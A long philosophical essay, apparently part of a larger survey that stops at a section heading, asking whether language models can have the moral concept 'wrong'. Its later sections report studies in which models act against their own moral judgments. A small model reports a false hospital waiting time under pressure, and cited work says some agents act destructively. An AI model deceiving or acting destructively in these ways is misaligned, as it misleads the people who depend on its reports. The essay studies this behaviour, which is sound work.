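Some critics think that no pattern among words could give a learner meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for this in 2020 with a thought experiment that Piantadosi and Hill retell. An octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly, but has no access to the things they are talking about. If it had to work out which of several objects was a coconut, knowing which other words go with "coconut" would not help, because it doesn't know what those words refer to either. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text is in the same position, however good its predictions become.

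This objection is serious for "cruel". A model may have learned that cruelty involves suffering, and that suffering involves pain and tears. But if it has only connected these words with other words, it is hard to see what makes its word "cruel" refer to something that happens to people.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus test rests on the false assumption that reference determines meaning. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to its referent, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist, or a perpetual motion machine, which couldn't. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. The octopus lacks the referential part of the role of "coconut" but has much of the rest, rather like people who had a concept of water before anyone knew that water was H₂O.

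The reply works better for "wrong" than for "coconut", since nobody recognises wrongness by its shape. But the worry remains, because "wrong" has inferential links to "pain" and "humiliation", which are words for things people undergo. If a model's "pain" were empty, its "wrong" would be rather hollow too.

Piantadosi and Hill also argue that if meaning arises from the relations among a system's internal states, we cannot tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective. We have to examine how its states are related. They think that training on text could produce the right relations, because human concepts produced the text. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them, and a model might similarly learn the roles of people's concepts from what they wrote.

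Some evidence suggests that learners can recover this kind of hidden structure. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, often places the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training never included one. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered important features of how colours are arranged by similarity. In another study, models could align their own arrangement with the real one after a few examples connecting words to the world. An octopus with that ability might be able to identify a coconut once somebody had shown it a few other objects.

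The argument refutes the view that the training objective settles the matter. It gives weaker support to the claim that models have learned the role of "wrong", because the causes of moral text are harder to infer than the cause of the moon's orbit. Gravity explains nearly all of the moon's movement, whereas people call things wrong not only because they think so, but also to fit in, to frighten their children or to damage a rival. A model trained on such text might end up with a concept of what one had better condemn in public, and that concept would predict moral text very well.

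If Piantadosi and Hill are right about where meaning comes from, the evidence has to come from inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have decoded moral categories from models' internal activations, but this doesn't yet tell us how the models use them. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers in language processing thought that training only on text could give a model some nontrivial understanding of language.

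### Answering for what one says

Piantadosi and Hill's theory concerns how states inside a model are related. Brandom thinks that meaning also requires a social practice. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as a person. But when a person says "That's red", she commits herself to whatever follows from it, and she owes a reason if someone has good grounds for doubting her. If she cannot give one, other people are no longer entitled to repeat the claim on her authority. Brandom compares this to keeping score: each participant tracks what everyone is committed to and entitled to, and understanding a remark means knowing how it changes the score.

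Arai and Tsugawa think that models take part in such a practice through post-training, where a bad rating from a human works as a sanction for saying something incorrect. On this account, the correctness of a model's outputs comes from its interaction with people.

But a bad rating is not much like a challenge in Brandom's sense. A challenge calls for a reason, which the speaker can give. Someone who called Dana cruel and met with general disapproval could also ask what was wrong with the remark. A model in post-training cannot defend a response that a rater disliked, and the rating changes its weights whether or not the rater was right. Arai and Tsugawa themselves say that a model would probably start giving unethical responses if raters consistently marked the ethical ones down. They also leave open whether models are rational in the way Brandom requires, and they note that his theory deals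 with separate propositions, while models compute with continuous vectors.

Conversation is a better place to look for commitments than training. When a user objects that Dana's brother deserved it, a model can give reasons for still calling her cruel, or withdraw the charge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of how well models meet the obligations that assertions create. For example, a speaker who asserts that Paris is the capital of France cannot coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. Likewise, a model that called Dana cruel and then denied that there was any reason for her not to read the diary would fail to keep to its own claim.

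One such failure would not show that the model lacks the concept. Brandom describes a microbiologist who infers from a patient's symptoms that a bacterium is *E. coli* and then sees it turn a colour that *E. coli* doesn't turn. She has incompatible beliefs and isn't entitled to either of them, but she understands both. It matters that she treats the conflict as something she has to sort out. A model would be doing something similar if it looked for the mistake, but not if it apologised and agreed with whatever the user had said last.

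Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom to argue that no behaviour of this kind could be enough. On his account, models produce candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, but only humans keep score. Undertaking a commitment, he says, means occupying a position among others who can challenge you, sanction you, and make you bear the consequences when you lose your entitlement. Because that position is a standing rather than a skill, a more capable model is no closer to having it.

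Fenoglio is right that a model loses very little when it cannot justify what it has said. But social standing seems to be the wrong test for having a concept. Many societies refused to hear the testimony of slaves, who understood cruelty better than the people refusing to listen. Fenoglio could answer that the slaves still held one another to account. The test would then be whether someone takes part in some practice of giving reasons, and he leaves open whether artificial systems could do so under future institutions. Brandom goes further, saying that a community of digital computers would qualify as potential interlocutors if its practices had the right structure. So Brandom's theory doesn't exclude machines, but it requires more than a record of which sentences follow which.

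### Does the corpus already contain the concept?

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, claim that the patterns of moral words in text are enough for a model to grasp moral concepts. They define the concept of fairness as everything that "fairness" signifies together with everything that signifies it. On their view, values are social objects that belong to society as a whole, which we can treat as if it were a single bearer of meanings. The corpus of all text is a very good model of society, and a large language model approximates that corpus, so the model has already grasped morality "in concept" before any post-training. Post-training then removes most of the moral outlooks the model has absorbed and leaves the values of its developers.

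The conclusion depends on defining a concept as the sum of everything people have connected with a word. By that definition, a model that has absorbed the connections has the concept. But such a sum doesn't exclude anything. Some people have written that humiliating a defeated enemy is shameful and others that it is glorious, and the sum includes both. Pock and colleagues accept this, and say that society's meanings are in constant conflict and that no unified conception of a value is attainable. If so, no connection is a fixed part of what "wrong" means. Even if they are right about what models grasp, that grasp could not reveal a conceptual truth.

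Pock and colleagues' view also makes it hard for a model to be mistaken about morality. They imagine a model that finds nothing objectionable in "helping a friend spread fake news", and they suggest that we might take this as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society. Perhaps it is, but if every such answer counts as a report of someone's morality, then no answer is a mistake about morality, and a thinker who has the concept "wrong" can misapply it. They also concede that models do not have intentions and do not give some contexts priority over others. A model so described seems much like a library, in that it contains moral views without holding any.

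### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words mean nothing because the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires. Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in the window, believes it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, and everybody else can see that. Most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal, even though her listeners had every reason to interpret her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from cases like this that any string of marks could mean indefinitely many things, and that the speaker's intentions determine which of them it means, within the limits that convention sets. The same would hold for "wrong", which can be used to criticise an action morally or to say that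 someone boarded the wrong train.

The intentions need not be conscious or sophisticated. The speaker only needs an internal representation of bats, the animals, that explains why she says "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even this. A model receives numbered tokens, which often don't correspond to meaningful units, and it encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. Its training concerns only which tokens go with which. When its output seems meaningful, readers are supplying the meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like a sentence.

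They argue separately against conceptual-role theory, using the word "and" as an example. A conceptual-role theorist might say that a system means *and* by "and" if it moves from A and B taken separately to "A and B", and back again. But an electrical AND-gate can have this structure too. It gives a high voltage when both of its inputs are high, without meaning anything by it. The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B are already propositions, so it cannot be what gives a system its first meanings. The same would apply to "cruel". A network of states could have exactly the structure of human thought about cruelty, suffering and blame without being about any of them.

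They strengthen the point by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the outputs aren't sensitive to meaning at all.

A defender of models can reply that the claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing. As Millière and Buckner explain, each token starts with a generic vector, which the network repeatedly updates using information from the surrounding tokens. By the later layers, "bat" has different representations in a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball. The defender can also argue that if an implicit intention is just an internal representation that explains an output, we can find out whether a model has any by looking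 for such representations and interfering with them, and that describing how the model learned cannot rule them out.

English* is also harder to imagine than it seems. If "cruel" meant *kind* there and nothing else changed, people would not use it when writing about victims' tears. For the statistics to stay the same, "tears", "victim", "sorry" and many other words would have to change their meanings to match. A conceptual-role theorist will say that the words of English* play the same roles as ours and so express the same concepts, whatever they refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye will not accept this, because they think that meaning involves reference. Their example shows that a network of roles doesn't determine what the words refer to, but it doesn't show that the network is meaningless.

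The AND-gate is a harder problem. A richer network fits fewer interpretations than a single gate, but always more than one, so something outside the network has to connect it to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism requires this connection. Brandom's theory includes moves into language, as when someone sees a child crying and says so, and moves out of it into action. Arai and Tsugawa accept that models limited to text satisfy only a more extreme inferentialism than Brandom's, one that leaves perception out, though they think models that also process images could meet his version. The defender could instead argue that a model's words are connected to the world through the people who wrote the text, but then inference alone no longer gives the words their meaning.

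### Which inferences make up "wrong"?

Even if some of a model's states do play inferential roles, as the defender claims, we still have to say which inferences constitute the concept "wrong". Not all of them can, because two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to lie to a burglar draw different inferences with the word. If that gave them different concepts, they would not be disagreeing.

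The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this problem for inferential theories in general. Someone may infer that a brown cow is dangerous, but if brown cows are dangerous, that is a fact about cows, not about what "brown" and "cow" mean. Arai and Tsugawa point out that a model's training text does not mark this difference between sentences such as "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous." Following W. V. O. Quine, they reply that no sharp difference exists, for models or for people, because both sentences reflect how a community has come to talk.

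That may be a good defence of inferentialism, but it doesn't help the argument that models can know the moral fixed points by understanding them. If no truths hold in virtue of concepts alone, the fixed points don't either, and the argument fails at its first step.

So anyone who wants to keep the argument has to say that some inferences are part of the concept and others are not. Suppose the fixed points are part of it. To have the concept "wrong", a thinker must then be ready to infer "this is pro tanto wrong" from "this humiliates someone simply for pleasure". A model that has the concept will make that inference, other things being equal. But having the concept doesn't explain why the model makes it, any more than being a bachelor explains why a man is unmarried. We also couldn't first establish that the model has the concept and then predict its verdict on humiliation, because the verdict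 is part of what we would have to establish.

Suppose instead that the concept includes only more general inferences: that there is reason not to do what is wrong, that people who do wrong without an excuse deserve blame, and that two acts cannot differ only in that one of them is wrong. A model could master all of these and have no view about humiliation. The people in Evers and Streumer's example, who condemn *stopping* recreational slaughter, could master them too. They blame those who stop it and see a reason not to stop, so their inferences have the same general form as everyone else's. Brandom seems to favour this option. He says that to accept "It is wrong to cause pain to no purpose" is to commit oneself to a pattern of reasoning about what to do, and he treats the justification of such commitments as a further question.

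Deriving the fixed points from the general inferences and an understanding of humiliation would require a premise connecting the two, for example that suffering inflicted merely for amusement counts against an act. That premise is effectively another fixed point. If it is part of the concept, then possessing the concept again requires assenting to a fixed point. If it isn't, the thinker has to get it from somewhere else. A person might get it from sympathy or from her upbringing. A model could get it from the many sentences in its training text in which people condemn humiliation, or from raters who preferred the responses that condemned it.

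## Must whoever has the concept "wrong" be guided by it?

Many philosophers believe that having the concept "wrong" requires mastering both the inferences around it and its practical role, which links judgments to preference, intention or action. Someone who has mastered only the inferences will conclude that there is reason not to do what is wrong, but that conclusion is just another claim, and they could go on moving from claim to claim without ever deciding to do or avoid anything.

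They think so mainly because moral judgments seem to bear on choice in a special way. If somebody tells Dana that reading her brother's diary aloud would take all evening, she can reasonably answer "So what?" That answer is much odder if she has just agreed that reading it would be wrong. Sinclair (2017) notes in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* that many philosophers use this difference to explain why definitions of "wrong" in nonmoral terms always seem to leave something out. A rational person can be indifferent to any nonmoral fact, but they think she can't be indifferent to the fact that an act is wrong.

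According to motivational internalism, anyone who properly grasps the concept "wrong" and judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it, though other motives may outweigh that one. The standard objection is the amoralist, a person who seems to understand perfectly well that an act is wrong and not to care.

Alternatively, the practical role of moral words may belong to what people usually *do* with them rather than to what they mean. Vayrynen (2022), in *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, questions the standard assumption that this role is part of their meaning, and notes that philosophers rarely defend or even spell out that assumption. If it is false, a model's word "wrong" could mean *wrong* even if the model's actions never depended on it.

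### A rule that ends in an intention

Ralph Wedgwood did spell the assumption out. In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), he proposed that a moral term gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, the kind of reasoning that ends in an intention or an action. His example is the concept of one action being, all things considered, a better thing for me to do at a certain time than another. The basic rule for this concept, in Sinclair's notation, is:

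B(x, y, me, t) → intention to do x rather than y, if I do either

The left side is the judgment that x is the better thing for me to do at time t. The arrow means that accepting this judgment commits the thinker to the intention on the right, in the sense that if it is rational for her to accept the judgment, it is rational for her to have the intention. So if Dana judges that it would be better to put the diary back than to read it aloud, she is committed to intending to put it back rather than read it aloud, if she does either.

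To have the concept, Dana must be disposed to follow this rule, and not merely by luck or because she has some separate justification for following it. Suppose a clerk intends to do whatever he calls "better" only because his employer has told him that the office runs more smoothly when he does. On Wedgwood's account, the clerk has not mastered the concept.

The rule covers overall verdicts, while the moral fixed points are only claims that certain acts are pro tanto wrong. A woman can believe that breaking her promise is pro tanto wrong and still rationally break it to drive a child to hospital. A similar rule for "pro tanto wrong" would have to be weaker, perhaps that the judgment commits her to giving the wrongness some weight against the act. No single choice could show that she had broken this rule, because she might have given the wrongness some weight and found the reasons for the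 act stronger.

### Does a practical role need desires?

Conceptual-role theorists disagree about what kind of role a moral concept has, and Sinclair sorts their views along three dimensions. A *narrow* role connects only states inside the thinker's head, while a *wide* role also includes connections to the world, such as a requirement that H₂O normally cause people's thoughts about water. A *normative* role concerns which states make others rational, while a *non-normative* role concerns which states tend to produce others. A *purely doxastic* role leads only to beliefs or similar states, while a *conative* role also leads to desires, intentions or other motivating states. The role Wedgwood gives "better" is narrow, normative and conative.

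Sinclair argues that the role of a moral concept must involve desire-like states, because a role involving only beliefs can't explain why moral judgments are practical. This argument will persuade only someone who already accepts a necessary link between moral judgment and motivation. His argument against wide roles, which include the outside causes of a thought, gives some independent support for including motivating states. Imagine two communities whose moral thinking works the same way internally. In one, people's thoughts about what is right mostly respond to an act's consequences, and in the other they mostly respond to whether it fulfils certain duties. If these outside causes fixed the concept, the two communities would mean different things by "right", and would talk past each other when one called an act right and the other denied it. But they seem to disagree. Desire-like states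 can explain the disagreement, since one community favours the act and the other opposes it.

A conative role may still be too thin to give a concept its reference. Wedgwood thinks that his rule also determines what "better" refers to, namely the relation that holds between two actions exactly when it is correct to prefer the first and a mistake to prefer the second. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that the rule is not enough to determine this. Suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide which of two actions to call "better", and always forms the matching intention. She follows the rule, but nothing about her use of the word suggests that she is trying to get some normative property right, so there is no good reason to say that her word refers to one. If competence instead requires her to understand the rule as being about what is rational or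 correct, she must already have normative concepts, and the rule can't explain how anyone comes to have them.

Wedgwood could answer that other arguments show moral concepts refer to real properties, and that the rule only determines which ones. Sinclair objects that two concepts could then have the same rule even though only one referred to anything, so mastering a concept would no longer determine what it contributes to the truth of a thought. Sinclair compares moral concepts with "not", which has a definite role in reasoning without standing for a property. He concludes that the best conceptual-role theory supports non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are motivating states like desires rather than beliefs about a moral reality.

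This debate matters for the fixed points because people can be guided by a moral word whatever they apply it to. The coin-tosser could call anything better, and a model that reliably avoided whatever it called wrong could call anything wrong. The people in Evers and Streumer's example, who condemn *stopping* recreational slaughter, are also guided by their verdicts. Adding a practical role therefore makes it harder to have the concept "wrong", but it doesn't make the judgment that humiliating people for pleasure is wrong follow any more automatically from having the concept. A non-cognitivist can still call that judgment true, if "it is true that humiliating people for pleasure is wrong" means no more than "humiliating people for pleasure is wrong". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, as nonnaturalists, want it to be true in a stronger sense.

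### What is the system for?

A base model continues text and makes no choices of its own, so it seems to fail any practical requirement. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 for the broader conclusion that systems that only predict text lack even ordinary concepts such as "skin" and "rash". On his view, a representation's function is to carry information about some state of affairs, and what a system represents depends on what it needs to keep track of to do its own job.

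A chatbot built to diagnose patients and alert the emergency services would need to keep track of whether the user has a rash, because its advice would likely be bad if it got this wrong. Butlin thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed to represent only words, because its job was to continue text. If it correctly answered that Richard I was king of England before John, it might have represented only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Using GPT-3 as a reference book wouldn't change what it represents, because only the functions that guided how a system was made determine that.

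On this argument, GPT-3 could represent the word "wrong" but not wrongness. Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that representing the world might itself be a good way to predict text. They describe a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model seems to have kept track of a board in order to continue the lists. The example is weaker evidence that a model could represent wrongness, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas a list of things people have called wrong does not determine which acts are wrong.

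Butlin's own principle is now rather favourable to many models. Developers train them to fix software, search the web and operate other programs, and success at these tasks depends on more than predicting the next word. A coding agent that misrepresents a file's contents will probably fail its task, just as the medical chatbot will if it misses the rash.

It's less clear that any model has a function for which it matters whether an act is *wrong*. The best candidate is avoiding harm, since developers aim to make models harmless in post-training. Models have this function if the developers' aim determines their function, but if what training actually rewarded determines it, they may only have the function of avoiding what human raters mark down. Butlin's account appeals to the intended performance that guided how a system was made. This favours avoiding harm as the function, but doesn't clearly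 settle cases in which the raters mistook something harmful for something harmless. Avoiding harm is also not quite the same as avoiding wrongdoing, since someone can do wrong by breaking a promise to a dying friend without harming anybody.

### Do models want anything?

Wedgwood's rule ends in an intention, and Sinclair's preferred theories require some desire-like state. So on these theories, a model can have the concept "wrong" only if it has such states. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

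The question is difficult partly because philosophers disagree about what a desire is. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever desires best explain its behaviour. Representationalists require internal states that play the right causal role, and behaviour alone can't establish that a system has them. Coding agents do well by the interpretationist standard. They break a task into smaller goals, write and test code across many files, and change their plans when something fails, and the natural explanation is that they want to finish the task.

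Goldstein and Levinstein also give several reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and current training methods seem to produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The first two reasons don't seem decisive. Employees act on goals that other people set, and a man with severe amnesia can intend to make a cup of tea. The third is more serious, as Goldstein and Levinstein also think. If slightly rewording a question makes a model pursue something quite different, it is hard to say what its goal was.

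They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires. The second is that the changes in behaviour might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second reply would allow models to have desires, but it would not show that the concept "wrong" guides their actions. A model that avoided wrong acts only because doing so pleased users would resemble the clerk who complies for the sake of the office.

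Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a system without any conscious experience could in principle have a sense of justice. They take the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a person if she has a conception of the good and a sense of justice. For Rawls, a sense of justice is the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them and act *from* them, which requires more than happening to conform to them. If this argument is right, the practical role of "wrong" may not require guilt or sympathy either, although some readers will suspect that a machine without feelings could not be guided by morality at all.

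They deny that any current AI system has a sense of justice, and they don't expect future systems to develop one spontaneously. Developers would probably have to design for it, and the capacity would have to be robust and persist over time. But this is a standard for persons, and it is higher than any plausible standard for having a concept. In his definition of a sense of justice, Rawls lists understanding a principle separately from acting from it, which suggests that one can understand a principle without acting from it.

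### When judgment and choice come apart

If "wrong" has a practical role in a model, the model's choices should tend to fit its judgments. Researchers have begun to test this, though they don't all measure the same thing.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values models report with the advice they choose. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, a standard questionnaire about ten broad values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models then chose between possible actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. In one, a mother learns that her former partner is taking their three-year-old son to meet his new girlfriend, although the parents had agreed to discuss this first. She could insist on being consulted next time, propose a meeting, focus on the fun her son will have, or appeal to the values the parents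 once shared.

The two sets of results were only loosely related. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation, the average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 human participants, so models don't look very different from people in this respect. But the study provides little evidence about "wrong", because someone who cares a great deal about security might still advise the mother to propose a meeting without failing to act on any moral judgment of her own.

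*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* comes closer, because it does ask models for moral verdicts. It gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 scenarios of moral dumbfounding, in which people firmly condemn an act but cannot find a good reason to, typically because the act is disgusting and harms nobody. The models' judgments were similar to people's but slightly more lenient, and how bothersome an act seemed predicted their judgments better than how harmful it seemed. In a second experiment, GPT-5 worked as an agent that could help users carry out their plans. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but frequently helped with them when asked. It always refused in a control scenario where the user had an explicitly malicious purpose.

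This behaviour need not be a failure to act on a judgment. A butcher might think it wrong to eat a pet and still believe the decision belongs to the owner. The refusals also suggest that some of GPT-5's evaluations affect what it does. Perhaps judging an act malicious influences GPT-5's behaviour in a way that judging it wrong does not, or perhaps GPT-5 gives "wrong" less weight when nobody gets hurt. Either way, the harmless cases are a poor guide to the fixed points, most of which concern acts that hurt or fail other people.

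Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested more directly whether models do what they judge wrong. In one of his 248 scenarios, a hospital administrator has to report the emergency room's average waiting time. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including the administrator's own. In one conversation, the model reasoned about which option the administrator should choose. In others, it was told that it *was* the administrator and had to answer immediately with the letter of an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that the administrator should report the true figure, but it reported a false one in 20 of 32 attempts.

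Reblitz-Richardson calculated an overall rate from the scenarios in which OLMo-3's judgment was stable and it took the prohibited option at least some of the time. In 19 per cent of these, the model usually acted against its own judgment under pressure. The rate was 10 per cent when he removed the pressure, and 58 per cent when an instruction ordered the model to take the prohibited option. The effect of pressure is fairly small, and its uncertainty range on this measure extends to zero. On a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave each option, the effect was about 5 percentage points, with a range from 2 to 9. The effect was somewhat larger where the model's judgment was most consistent, so the gap is unlikely to reflect only indecision.

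Whether a model had such a gap depended on its post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one. Tulu 3, which another developer made from the same pretrained Llama weights, had no detectable gap, and neither did two other models. If the link between judgment and choice is part of having the concept "wrong", pretraining on text doesn't by itself determine whether a model has the concept.

All five models were small, and larger ones may behave differently, though not necessarily better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models that do well on tests of moral judgment can act destructively as autonomous agents when their goals conflict or they face social pressure.

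### Missing role or weak will?

A doctor who takes a bribe while believing that she shouldn't still has the concept "wrong". Most practical-role theories allow for this. Wedgwood requires a general disposition to follow his rule, and a person with that disposition can still fail to intend what she judges best. Evidence that a model lacks the concept would have to show that its moral judgments make little or no difference to its choices.

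Reblitz-Richardson's results don't show this. OLMo-3's usual choice agreed with its judgment in the other four fifths of the scenarios behind the 19 per cent figure. But this agreement doesn't show that the judgment guided the choice either. The model judged and chose in separate conversations, so the same training could have produced both answers independently. Wedgwood's rule also concerns what *I* should do, and the model had only judged what the administrator should do.

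A better test would change the model's moral judgment and see whether its choice changed too. Reblitz-Richardson came closer when he had OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reason about what was at stake before acting. They then chose the prohibited option less often than after a nonmoral task of the same length, much as a weak-willed person may behave better after stopping to think. But reasoning also pushed OLMo-3 towards obeying a written rule when obeying it would harm someone absent. That looks more like the soldier who uses "wrong" for whatever his commander forbids than like weakness of will.

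Weakness of will also requires something that competes with the moral judgment. The administrator is afraid of losing a job, but the model has no job. Perhaps its training to complete tasks competes with its training to be honest, which would be a fair counterpart to temptation. Or perhaps a model told that it is a frightened administrator just does what such a person might do. In that case the false figure, like the sadistic tyrant's monologue, belongs to a character and is not evidence about the model's own concepts.

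On purely doxastic theories, having the concept requires only the right connections among beliefs or similar states, so none of this evidence would show that models lack it. On Wedgwood's theory, a base model lacks the concept "better thing for me to do" because it forms no intentions. A model that acts as an agent could have it, and the best reason to deny this would be evidence that its judgments don't affect what it does, which none of these studies provides. Non-cognitivists would deny the concept to any model without desire-like states, so their verdict on agents depends on whether the agents' behaviour is stable enough to reveal what they want. Only a theory on which moral judgment always prevails over other motives would imply that OLMo-3 lacks the concept just because it entered the false waiting time, and that theory would also imply that the doctor lacks it.

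## Can a model's "wrong" mean wrong because human speakers' word does?

People only half understand many of the words they use, but those words still mean what they do when others use them. According to externalism, this is possible because what a word or concept is about depends partly on the user's community, history or surroundings. If so, a model's word "wrong" might be about wrongness because the people who wrote its training text used the word that way, even if the model hasn't mastered the word's whole role in reasoning and choice.

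### Names, water and arthritis

Luke, a logic student, reads a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. But when Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, use this example to explain a view they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, that a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers links the present use to that person. Luke is part of such a chain, although he knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would not refer to anybody, because no chain connects the ants to Peano.

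Hilary Putnam argued similarly about words for natural kinds. On his imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Putnam also pointed out that speakers rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm".

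Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a person's community also helps to determine what he *thinks*. In his example, a patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. We would naturally say that he had falsely believed he had *arthritis* there, which means that he had the concept of arthritis all along but understood it incompletely.

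Suppose the same man, with the same body and aches, had grown up among people who also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. His belief would have been true, and it would have involved a different concept. The difference comes entirely from how other people use the word.

### Taking over a word's reference

Mandelkern and Linzen respond to arguments like the one about the octopus by pointing out that the strings of symbols a model receives have histories. Suppose that developers train a model on the sentence that Luke read, and the model then outputs it. Luke's ignorance didn't stop his word from referring to Peano, so a model's ignorance shouldn't either. Their key premise is that the model's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano in the right way, which depends on whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the name. They think its fairly ordinary conversation is some evidence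 that it does, but they leave the question open.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends the messages he composes. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. Its implications for models are less clear, because Izzy is human and we take for granted that he has thoughts and intentions.

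Externalists can also answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of English*, an imaginary language whose texts have the same statistics as English texts but different meanings. They can agree that a model trained on either language would have the same weights, but say that its words would mean different things depending on which language it was trained on, just as "water" means different things on the two planets.

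In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch defends a stronger conclusion than Mandelkern and Linzen do. He distinguishes fixing a word's reference from passing it on. A model can't look at a baby and name it, but it can receive a name that people already use. Kripke thought the receiver must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has started a new chain of reference.

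Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions. He thinks the intention matters only because it connects a speaker's later uses of a name with other people's earlier ones. Once she has learned the name, she doesn't have to renew the intention each time she speaks, as long as she doesn't decide to use the name differently. In a model, training makes the connection, since developers build models to use words as people use them in the training texts. Koch's argument therefore depends on the premise that another mechanism can replace the intention if it makes the same connection.

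Koch's premise has the odd implication that what "wrong" means in a model depends partly on what its developers were trying to do when they adjusted its use of the word after pretraining. Suppose they mark down every answer that calls eating meat wrong. If they do this because they think eating meat is permissible, they are changing the model's verdicts but not what the word means. If they do it because they want the model to output "wrong" for whatever breaks company policy, and the policy allows eating meat, they are doing something more like giving the word a new meaning. The two resulting models could behave identically even though "wrong" meant different things in them.

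### Is history enough?

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. On his view, to explain why one thing happened *rather than another*, we have to cite a cause that makes the difference. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since people on Earth never came across XYZ. But it doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so any causal chain that leads back to one also leads back to the other.

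Ostertag answers the suggestion that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who in scientific work use "water" only for pure H₂O, by arguing that even chemists' use varies. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction means something less exact than one studying the effects of different isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and it is hard to explain how they could do this without the beliefs and abilities that the simple appeal to history was supposed to avoid.

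This is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes what people's words refer to, but a weaker one to the argument about models. People refer to water rather than oxygen, so something must determine what their word refers to. Koch needs to add only that a model can inherit that reference, as Luke does with "Peano" without being able to explain what makes the name refer to Peano.

The history of the word "wrong" leaves more unsettled about what it refers to, because the acts people have called wrong have often also been harmful, forbidden, disgusting or unpopular. Perhaps people's intentions, or the way their judgments guide them, single out wrongness from these other features. A model's "wrong" could still inherit that reference, but only if reference can pass to a system that lacks whatever singled wrongness out.

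Ostertag's other objection concerns the intention to use a name as others do, which he thinks is an essential part of what makes the name refer. He accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's use, but he doubts that either is true. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the intention may be very slight, like the one we attribute to a small child who couldn't explain what a speech community is, but they don't claim to know whether models have even that.

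Kripke requires someone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Koch argues, reasonably, that this requirement is there to exclude people who give the name a new reference, such as someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". But if continuity with earlier use is all that matters, a photocopier seems to have it too.

### Meaning without a thinker

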